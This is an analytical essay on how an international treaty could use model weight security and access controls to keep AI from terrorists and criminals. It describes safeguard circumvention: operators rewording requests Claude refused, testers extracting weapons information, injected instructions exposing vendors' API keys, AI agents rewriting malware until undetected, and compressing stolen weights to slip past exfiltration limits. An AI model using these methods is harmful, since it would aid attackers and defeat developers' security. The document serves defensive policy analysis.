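# Model weight security and access controls in an AI treaty against terrorist and criminal misuse

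## How people reach an AI model, and what a treaty can regulate

Model weight security and access control are two ways of keeping powerful artificial intelligence away from terrorists and criminals. Weight security protects the computer file that holds a trained AI model. Access control governs who may use the model, for what purpose and under which restrictions. Some companies already do both voluntarily, and an international treaty could oblige governments to require both of every company. Other proposed AI treaties would regulate the specialised chips that models need, or the training of new models. The choice of what to regulate depends largely on how people gain access to a model's abilities.

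### From training to use

Developers train a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, by passing vast amounts of text through an algorithm on many chips. The algorithm adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) likens the weights to billions or trillions of dials. They contain most of what the model learned, and anyone with the file containing them and enough computers can run the model without repeating the training.

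The file that holds a model's weights is large but still easy to move. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of its Kimi K3 model. TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes (roughly half a byte per weight), which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

Running a trained model is called inference. A computer uses the model's weights to compute an answer to a user's request. A successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each inference, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), but the computer still needs the whole weight file. A model of this size therefore needs servers rather than a laptop. Servers can be rented, however, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that renting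 is the more common way to use AI chips.

Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples, and it changes the weights. Developers use it, among other things, to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Other safeguards are outside the weights, in the service through which people use the model: filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and rules for suspending accounts. A copy of the weights therefore includes the trained refusals but none of the other safeguards.

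The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service, whereas anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Krywko reports that American companies generally keep their most capable models closed, although OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight families, and that Moonshot releases the weights of its flagship model. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that open source traditionally means full transparency, and that many supposedly open AI releases leave out the training data or the full code. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs neither, because the weights are enough to run and alter it.

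### Five routes to a model's abilities

In November 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Users of either one do not receive a copy of the weights.

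Developers keep a great deal of control when people reach a model such as Fable through a public account. They can filter or refuse requests, tighten the safeguards overnight or close the account. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June, it diverted queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Developers are less sure who is using an account. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check of a government photo ID, with a live selfie in some cases, but the company was introducing it only for certain uses.

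A customer with a vetted account gives up anonymity and gets a model that refuses fewer requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, an early version that Anthropic considered too dangerous for wide release, while OpenAI was opening its own cybersecurity tools to a larger group of verified users. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) justified this approach by arguing that the risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

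Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the three tiers of access that Anthropic had by October. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission to find vulnerabilities, and it allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users and covers tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews applications for this tier together with the US government. In every tier, Anthropic retains data on members' activity by default and can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies. Membership relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the usual restrictions on biology still apply to a vetted penetration tester. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme with two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and warns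 that no contract or purchase guarantees admission.

Many customers reach a model through a business reseller. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude on their cloud platforms, and other software firms build it into their own products. These customers still don't receive the weights, but the developer may not know who they are or what they are doing. OpenAI has less information about users and their purposes on third-party platforms, and cited this as a reason to limit access to its more permissive models. Anthropic requires cloud customers to link their cloud account to an Anthropic account before they apply for vetted access. It also withholds most vetted access on Amazon's Bedrock platform, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. Anthropic requires a security firm to get separate approval before using its vetted access for clients. In one approved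 arrangement, the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only the finished work. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling or passing on their access. There is still a market of unauthorised resellers, and Qian (2026) observes that the developer then sees the reseller but not the person using the model through it.

Once people download a model, its developer can't see how they use it. Moonshot posted K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and anyone with the hardware can now run it in private. That privacy can benefit legitimate users as well as criminals. After a security incident in July 2026, for example, Hugging Face's staff studied the attack with another open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on their own servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions as a benefit that no attacker data left the company's systems.

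Once a model has been downloaded, its developer has little control over it beyond the licence terms. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms are easy to enforce, and cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. The developer also can't recall the file. Users can remove the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it at little cost, and some weaken them by accident while adapting a model for harmless work. Hosting companies also offer open-weight models as a service and could check their customers, but anyone they turned away could still download the model.

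Someone who steals the weights gets the same freedom, possibly without the developer's knowledge. The developer's only control is the security it put in place beforehand. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND, grades that security in five levels. Stealing the weights differs from breaking into the service, though headline writers confuse the two. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that an unauthorised third party had gained access to the restricted model, apparently by guessing where it was located. A developer can end that kind of access once it notices, but it can't do the same to someone who has copied the weights.

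### Non-state actors and the misuse that governments fear

Diplomats call the people such a treaty would keep out "non-state actors", a group the United States and China addressed in a statement of May 2026. UN Security Council *Resolution 1540* (2004), which deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, defines a non-state actor as any person or organisation that carries out the activities it covers without lawful authority from a government. Motive is irrelevant to this definition, and the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* confirms that the Council deliberately used a broader concept than "terrorist". Read literally, the definition could include a company or a university laboratory.

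Different actors would probably take different routes to a model. A lone individual with little money and no organisation is likely to use a public account or download a model small enough to run on cheap hardware. A criminal business, such as a ransomware gang, wants income. It can pay for access, apply in a company's name and return after a ban. Terrorist groups seek political effect through violence, and a model would help them most where they lack trained people. State-backed proxies include hackers who work for an intelligence service while the government denies any link. They may have a state's money and spies behind them, so they are the most likely of these actors to steal well-guarded model weights.

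A proxy is also hard to fit into the definition, because its sponsor has authorised it in fact but perhaps not lawfully. A government that promises to police private actors may not want to police its own proxy. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese specialists, treats the threat as one that both governments have an interest in stopping. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor, agrees but adds that models, talent and cloud services cross between the state and non-state worlds. This seems right, and it means that a treaty against non-state misuse works best against people whom no government is protecting.

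Chan lists many possible misuses, including deepfakes, phishing and autonomous drones, but safeguards and vetting schemes focus mainly on two items on the list, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. In a cyberattack, a model can search for weaknesses in software and write programs that exploit them, with many copies working in parallel. Chan finds the biological case particularly concerning because AI could give untrained people some of the knowledge they lack. Specialists call the extra harm that an actor can do with a model "uplift". Qi cautions that the size of the uplift depends on the surroundings, and that AI-assisted biological design becomes most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak and materials cross borders easily.

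The abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack also have legitimate uses. A defender must find a software flaw before repairing it, and a vaccine researcher studies the same pathogens as a would-be attacker. Companies therefore vet users before giving them access to these abilities, instead of removing the abilities from the model.

### What a treaty's duties attach to

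Every arms control agreement needs to define what it regulates. Resolution 1540 covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and other means of delivery, and related materials, equipment and technology. Governments must account for these items, secure and physically protect them, police their movement across borders and control who the end users are. These duties suit a drum of chemicals, because it stays where someone put it and an inspector can count it. In the Brookings collection, Michael O'Hanlon argues that AI and microbiology will be harder to regulate than nuclear technology, because computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes arms control easier.

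That objection has less force against large collections of AI chips, the most tangible of the things a treaty could regulate. Anyone who wants to compute must have chips or rent them, and whoever has them can generally keep others from using them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts this with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy and share at almost no cost once they are published. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), chip registries are feasible in the near term, and shipments can already be tracked through customs data.

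Training runs are harder to observe because a run leaves no object behind except the weights. NVIDIA's H100 chips contain counters that record how much computing they do, and a treaty body could adapt these to measure a run. According to the same study, this approach is weak against an owner who means to cheat, because NVIDIA built the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering.

| Regulated object | Who holds it | Can an inspector count it? | Can someone copy it? |
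|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Cloud companies, developers and other owners | Yes, with registries and trade records | No, each one has to come from a factory |
| Training runs | The developer and the data centre | Partly, by metering the chips | Others can repeat a run if they have the chips, data and methods |
| Weights | The developer and its hosts; after release or theft, anyone | Authorised copies yes, other copies no | Yes, exactly and at almost no cost |
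| Access | The developer or reseller grants it, and the customer holds it | Accounts yes, the people behind them less surely | No, but customers can share or resell it |

Weights and access score worse than chips on two of these tests, and a treaty built on them would have to rely less on counting and more on the conduct of the companies that hold the models. Access controls also depend on weight security, because a developer can control access only while it and its chosen partners are the only ones with the weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own applications for some weeks before it published the weights, and during that time it could have turned a customer away. Since November 2026, a customer refused by Moonshot could download the weights instead.

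## Why misuse by terrorists and criminals depends on access more than training

Anyone who can download a model such as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and rent servers to run it has no reason to train one. The case for regulating access rather than training starts from this observation and has four premises:

1. Terrorist and criminal groups cannot afford to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time.
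2. They don't need to, because they can run a model that someone else has trained.
3. The harm comes from what people do with a model, not from its training.
4. Whoever holds the weights or runs the service can refuse or stop that use.

If all four are true, a limit on training does little about the misuse of existing models, while a limit on access directly affects it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reaches a similar view by considering deterrence. It argues that states can deter one another from reckless AI projects by threatening sabotage, but that terrorists are less predictable, so states have to limit what terrorists can do. It proposes doing this by tracking AI chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into AI services.

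The evidence for the premises is good on the cost of training and on criminals' use of existing models, more limited on how much harm the models add, and mixed on whether anyone can prevent that use.

### What a frontier model costs to train

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI's final training run for its Grok 4 model cost $490 million, based on 246 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips at a rental price of about $2 an hour. The estimate is rough because xAI's public statements about the run are vague. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. A group that rented 1,000 H100s would need 28 years to do the same computing.

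The final training run is also the smaller part of spending on research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and other research. Budgets have grown a great deal since. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, although this includes the cost of running models for customers.

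Criminals work with much smaller sums than training a frontier model requires. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking gang that wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from one victim. The gang would need about 200 payments of $2.5 million to cover Grok 4's final training run.

The premise is weaker for models somewhat behind the frontier. Denain and Wu also examined two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu's percentages imply that about $32 million of MiniMax's total and $27 million of Z.ai's went to final training runs. A very rich criminal business could find that much money, and the price of matching a given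 model tends to fall as other developers learn from the leading ones.

Training its own model would be a poor use of a terrorist or criminal group's money. The group would need skilled engineers and months of undisturbed work on many chips, and it would probably end up with a worse model than it could rent. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the computing used to train a model and its performance on standard tests, so a model trained with little computing is usually weak. *The Asymmetry of Adaptation*, by Berger, considers a more modest project, a custom model that recognises military targets for a drone. Even that would take thousands of images and a lot of computing, and Berger thinks it more realistic for an organisation like Al-Qaeda than for a small group of hackers.

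### Documented misuse, by route

Using a frontier model is far cheaper than training one. Chan puts the cost of access at several hundred dollars, roughly a millionth of the cost of Grok 4's final training run. AI companies' threat reports show that criminals and spies do use existing models.

Ordinary accounts are the best documented route to misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the figures don't describe all misuse of Claude. Of the people behind these accounts, 69% used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 54 used it to move from one computer to the next inside a network ("lateral movement"). Four in five misused Claude Code, a programming tool that can run commands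 itself.

Fraud is another common use of ordinary accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes an organised-crime network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its scams more efficient and free of errors. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* describes romance scams and fake legal services. Anthropic (2025) found criminals using AI to run a shop for stolen payment cards and a service selling synthetic identities. Companies sell some of the deception openly. In 2026 Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. The agency had published at least 8,913 articles, which hardly anyone seems to have read, and changed its political line to suit whoever was paying.

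Other attackers use stolen credentials. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use someone's paid account, and careless developers often leave keys in public code. In the spring of 2026 a single French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with a political cause) wrote a scanner to find these keys, then used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The program switched between keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and built a search engine that could look up the targeted movement's supporters by name.

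Anthropic banned accounts associated with affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. But the affiliates also took API keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A criminal can resell a stolen key or use it while the owner pays for the computing, and investigators at first see the owner's name.

The Russian-speaking gang went furthest. It planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then exposed the vendor's keys for several companies' models. The gang tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude, but every attempt failed. All the keys in these cases came from customers' systems, so the thieves could use the models but did not obtain their weights.

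There is much less evidence about open-weight models. Berger's main examples are WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots advertised to criminals on dark web forums. He reports that sellers build such tools on open models such as GPT-J and train them further on malware and phishing templates, though he allows that they may be less reliable than a mainstream model whose safeguards have been bypassed. Developers can't see how people use a downloaded model, so threat reports undercount open-weight misuse, perhaps badly. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence of how often criminals use open-weight models.

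No documented cyber case involves a criminal group training a large model from scratch. The closest cases are tools like WormGPT, whose makers fine-tuned a downloaded model. Some attackers also download ready-made software, such as the free PentAGI framework, which lets a model carry out the steps of an attack with little supervision. PentAGI still needs a model to direct it, and for now attackers get that model from someone else.

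### How much a model adds to the harm

Misuse harms people only when someone uses a model. A model that escaped its developer's control during training could also do damage, but Hendrycks and colleagues treat that danger as separate from terrorism. It is harder to establish how much worse an attack is when the attacker has a model.

Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another attack, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A hacktivist working alone built what would once have needed a team of programmers.

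These attacks still relied mostly on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI had seen no evidence by October 2025 that its models were giving attackers novel offensive capabilities. That finding is now out of date. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the attack worked on at least four sites. A Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, set up a process that found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. Finding such flaws is not new, but people with modest resources can now do much more of it.

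Guru and colleagues also tried to measure the trend by giving each attacker a score from 0 to 100, adding points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of attackers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They warn that better detection may explain part of the rise, and that the score, which measures how concerning a case is, doesn't predict whether the attack will succeed.

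These cases have no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same hackers would have achieved without Claude, and companies choose the most notable cases for their reports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, however, reported no detectable increase between polls in June and September 2026 in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But polls of individuals are a poor way to detect thefts from companies, and three months is a short time. The evidence supports a real gain for attackers in labour and speed, but it doesn't yet show widespread harm across the population.

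The biological evidence is more indirect, because it comes from developers' tests of whether a model knows things that would help someone make a weapon. Berger summarises several results from 2025. OpenAI judged GPT-5 to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping a novice cause severe biological harm, and switched on stronger safeguards. Anthropic also switched on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, which did better than earlier models in tests about acquiring viruses. Google saw a risk that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think would soon reach a "critical capability level", at which a model could significantly help an attacker with few resources to cause mass casualties. Newer models are more capable, but these tests still don't measure what a novice can do with cells and equipment after getting a model's explanation.

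*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) stresses that most AI-generated biological designs have no practical effect until someone makes and tests them, which usually requires an institution. Lack of access to a laboratory may therefore be a bigger obstacle for a terrorist than lack of knowledge. It is still reasonable to restrict biological help from AI before anyone has measured exactly how much it would help an attacker, because a successful attack could kill a great many people. The case for restriction rests more on the size of that possible harm than on documented attacks.

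### Who can stop the use

Companies refuse requests and close accounts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the operations it described and passed information to the authorities and other companies where it thought appropriate. It also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and it credits their safeguards. This evidence is limited because the cases ended in August 2026, when Fable had been available for less than three months and Mythos was open only to selected organisations.

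A user whose request is refused can often try another way. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the material to anonymous sources instead. When Claude objected to political criteria in a system for scoring journalists, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the system. Testers have also got past safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Berger cites an evaluation in which they extracted harmful information about these weapons from two Gemini 2.5 models in 28.2% of attempts on average, and from one of the models in 52% of attempts when they combined text with images.

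Companies can also be slow to notice misuse. The hacktivist had access for a month, and the ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company. Banning an attacker prevents the next attack, but it doesn't help people whose records are already for sale.

An attacker banned by one company can still turn to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. Chan worries about "safety arbitrage", where attackers seek the least restrictive model in either the United States or China, and he suggests common guidelines for both countries. The best reason to put access duties in a treaty is probably that a company acting alone mostly moves the problem to a less careful competitor.

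A deeper weakness of the fourth premise is that even if whoever holds the weights can refuse, they may not want to. Thieves and people who download open-weight models also hold the weights, so the premise is useful only while the weights stay with someone a government can hold responsible.

### Exceptions to the argument

Biological design tools are the clearest exception on cost. These AI models are trained on biological data such as protein sequences and structures, and scientists use them to predict a protein's shape or design new proteins. Some are far smaller than a large language model, and a university group can train one. Researchers at the University of Washington, for example, developed RFdiffusion, a widely used protein design tool. A limit on the amount of computing used in training would probably miss such models, and so would an access duty that covered only frontier models.

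Biological design tools are also hard to police by checking their output. Users can get around filters that search for forbidden words. Software can compare a new sequence with those of known pathogens, but a truly new design may resemble none of them, and nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence whether it will be harmful. Feldman and colleagues conclude that companies hosting these tools should check the user as well as the output, with stricter conditions for models that design whole genomes than for small protein models. Their proposal works only for tools that people use through a service, so it would not stop a group that trains its own.

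This exception is serious but fairly narrow. A person who can train a biological design tool, judge its results and make the product is already a capable scientist with a laboratory. Such people exist, but Chan is most concerned about untrained attackers. The gap between the two groups could shrink if general models become good at operating specialised tools for novices.

Limits on access are less of an obstacle for a group with a state sponsor. If a friendly government gives it a model's weights, the group needs neither to train a model nor to get past a company's checks. Weapons transfers suggest how this could work. Berger notes that the Qasef-1 drone used by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, is nearly identical to an Iranian model, and that Iran probably supplied the design and components. Investigators who examined these drones could trace parts to manufacturers in several countries.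 Weights would be easier to hand over, because they fit on a hard drive and have no physical parts to trace.

It can also be hard for outsiders to tell whether a group is private or working for a state. The Chinese-speaking group with the two undergraduates collected material that matched state intelligence priorities and searched the networks of foreign governments. Yet one of the students was still interviewing for a hacking job at a security company, and the group's hands-on break-ins were all at targets inside China. Anthropic called it an espionage operation, but a treaty body would struggle to decide whether these people were acting for a government. If they were, requiring that government to control access would achieve little. A limit on training would at least apply to the sponsor itself, if the sponsor had accepted the limit and others could check compliance.

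Many harms don't need a frontier model. ISIS has published news bulletins with AI-generated presenters made to resemble Al Jazeera's. Researchers counted 440 cases between 2016 and 2022 in which non-state groups used armed drones. Adding AI to a drone takes a small image-recognition model, which developers can shrink by up to 75% to run on a cheap onboard processor. Most of the cybercrime described above also used models below Anthropic's top tier.

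Limiting the training of frontier models or requiring controls on access to them would do little about these cases. A treaty could reasonably leave most of them to the police, since a romance scam or a propaganda video doesn't threaten thousands of lives at once. But governments would be promising too much if they told their citizens that controls on frontier models would end AI crime.

### Control further downstream

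Some specialists would focus more of the effort on the points where an attacker has to act in the world. In the same collection as Chan's essay, Michael O'Hanlon recommends screening people who want to use advanced tools for making DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can also compare each order with known pathogens and refuse dangerous orders. The equivalent in cybersecurity is to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Qi Haotian likewise prefers stronger institutions and technical safeguards to broad limits on the spread of AI, which he thinks could hold back developing countries.

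There are good reasons for this view. A DNA company can turn down a dangerous order whether the customer designed it with Claude, a stolen model or a textbook. A patched server resists every attacker who relies on the old flaw. These controls keep working after someone publishes a model's weights, when access controls no longer work. The 2026 cases also support the view, since many of the intrusions began with stolen login details or an unpatched device.

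They also show its limits. Opportunistic hackers race to exploit a flaw after a fix is released but before everyone has installed it, and AI makes them faster. A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the one known publicly as Midnight Blizzard, had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Defenders used to force such groups into slow, laborious work each time they detected a tool, and automation removes much of that work.

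DNA screening that compares orders only with known pathogens can miss a new design, for the same reason that a filter on a biological design tool can. Chan adds that AI might help an attacker with a later step, spreading the pathogen after the DNA has been delivered, which would otherwise be a major obstacle.

Downstream security also requires the cooperation of every hospital, town council and small business that runs software, and of every supplier of DNA. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so a government can reach them more easily. The two approaches work best together. Access controls can give defenders time to make repairs, and repairs limit the damage when access controls fail. The case for downstream security is especially strong in biology, where physical materials matter and suppliers are relatively few. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker who needs only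 a computer doesn't have to order anything from a supplier who could refuse.

### What limits on training still do

Limits on training determine which capabilities exist for anyone to misuse, because nobody can steal, rent or download a model that no one has trained. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Because computing and performance are closely linked, companies have more capable models to guard each year that passes without a limit. A limit on training is the only control that acts before any weights exist, which matters most for a capability so dangerous that a single leak would be a disaster.

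Such a limit has to cover states, which makes it harder to agree on. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a halt to development would last, because armed forces want the hacking abilities a halt would aim to prevent, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect more agreement on terrorism, since every state has an interest in keeping such abilities from terrorists. Chip controls are relevant to both aims, because a terrorist group without chips can neither train a model nor run thousands of copies of one, unless it can rent the computing.

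Rules on training could also address what a model learns instead of how large it is. Berger describes research in which Anthropic removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its models' training text. The models' accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%. The reduction is incomplete, and a determined group might restore some of the knowledge by fine-tuning. But the reduction remains when someone copies the weights, unlike an account ban or a filter on a service.

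## What a duty to secure model weights would require

Because access controls depend on weight security, a treaty would first have to specify how well developers must guard the weights. A general duty to keep them safe would be too vague, because a start-up that rents its servers and a defence contractor would interpret it differently. Most of the vocabulary for a more exact standard comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) published after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

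### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights ("attack vectors") in nine categories. Many are ordinary hacking, such as running code through a flaw in unpatched software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. A thief may also find a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Other methods need no hacking, such as bribery, extortion, tampering with a supplier's equipment and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 methods somewhere.

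A thief needs only one route, so strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. Excellent software security won't prevent theft if an outsider can bribe an engineer who is allowed to copy the weights.

RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and pairs each class with a security level that should stop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions with the size and budget of a typical operation.

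| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Software updates, multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
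| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Strict limits on who can reach the weights; staff screening |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data |
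| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete network isolation; protection equal to that of top-secret material |

SL3 best fits a treaty against terrorists and criminals because RAND lists both among the attackers that SL3 should stop. SL2 would not protect against insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

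SL3 mostly means letting fewer people access the weights and giving those people fewer ways to copy them. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, with limits on how much data they can take out. Up to 50 could work more freely on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. Only 20 could make copies. Two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code, and every six months the company would screen staff with access. It would also hire an elite outside team to attack its systems, giving the team the design documents and an employee's login. The weights also need two independent layers of defence, each able to protect them if the other fails completely.

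SL3 also bars outside services from accessing the weights. This is hard to reconcile with selling a model through another company's cloud, unless the cloud's chips can hide the weights from the cloud operator. Confidential computing does this by keeping the weights encrypted except inside a sealed part of the chip. RAND places the technique in SL4, and in 2024 did not consider it ready for everyday use.

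States may hold large stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about, so at SL4 a company stops trusting software for its most important protections and builds them into hardware. It also bans phones and laptops from the area around the weights and maintains four independent layers of defence. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet these conditions. SL5 requires eight layers, and in 2024 RAND considered it unachievable for any company, at least without help from national security agencies.

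The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access. RAND warns that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so treaty drafters could not simply copy them.

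State-backed proxies complicate the choice of SL3. RAND classifies attackers by capacity rather than legal status, so a hacking group with an intelligence service's tools belongs in the fourth class, and SL3 alone would probably not stop it.

### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights helps defenders, because a thief who breaks in over the internet must still move a very large file out. At SL4, RAND recommends hardware, such as cables with limited bandwidth, that limits the total amount of data that can leave the protected site. It suggests, as an example, a yearly limit of 5% of the size of the weights, but says the figure needs more research.

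To see how such a limit works, suppose that a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and a thief can send out 100 kilobytes a second without attracting attention. Sending the whole file would take about 231 days. Compressing it 16-fold first would cut that to about 14 days, and compressing it 100-fold would cut it to just over 2.

Those two ratios come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Developers already compress models, but a commercial model has to work as soon as it is loaded, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. Brown and colleagues tested this by compressing a small model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After repair training on roughly 0.01% as much text as the original training used, the model scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% before compression.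 They call this 16-fold compression, although going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is nearer to 14-fold.

The evidence for 100-fold compression is much weaker. Brown and colleagues compressed a 70-billion-weight model to 0.1 bits per weight and found that the restored weights were still close to the originals, but they did not fully test what the restored model could do. In another experiment, compressing a 7-billion-weight model to about 1.5 bits per weight lowered its score on the knowledge test from 70.5% to 48.5%, though it had received far less repair training than the small model. The compression ratios also assume that the original file has 16 bits per weight. Moonshot published Kimi K3 at only about 4.5 bits per weight, so compressing that file to 1.15 bits per weight would make it about four times smaller.

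A slow transfer gives the defender more time to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day, *p*, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table applies this formula to the illustrative 2-terabyte file with a 1% daily chance of detection, and also shows how long the theft would take under RAND's example of a 5% yearly cap.

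| Compression | Time at 100 kilobytes a second | Chance of finishing unnoticed | Time under a 5% yearly cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 231 days | 10% | 20 years |
| 16-fold | 14 days | 86% | 15 months |
| 100-fold | 2 days | 98% | 10 weeks |

Detection matters as much as speed. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, and at that rate even the 231-day theft would succeed about 79% of the time. They acknowledge that the formula leaves out the possibility that a thief who moves more data each day is easier to spot.

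RAND partly anticipated this problem. It advises companies to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, because a compressed or partial copy might still be dangerous. In the example, this would lower the cap from 100 gigabytes a year to 10, and a thief who had compressed the file 100-fold would need two years to get it out.

Such tight limits are hard to combine with a popular product. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, a site with a cap of 100 gigabytes a year could serve only about 9,000 people, or perhaps a few times as many if it compressed the text. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others expected severe harm to legitimate use. The limits suit a model under development much better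 than one with millions of customers.

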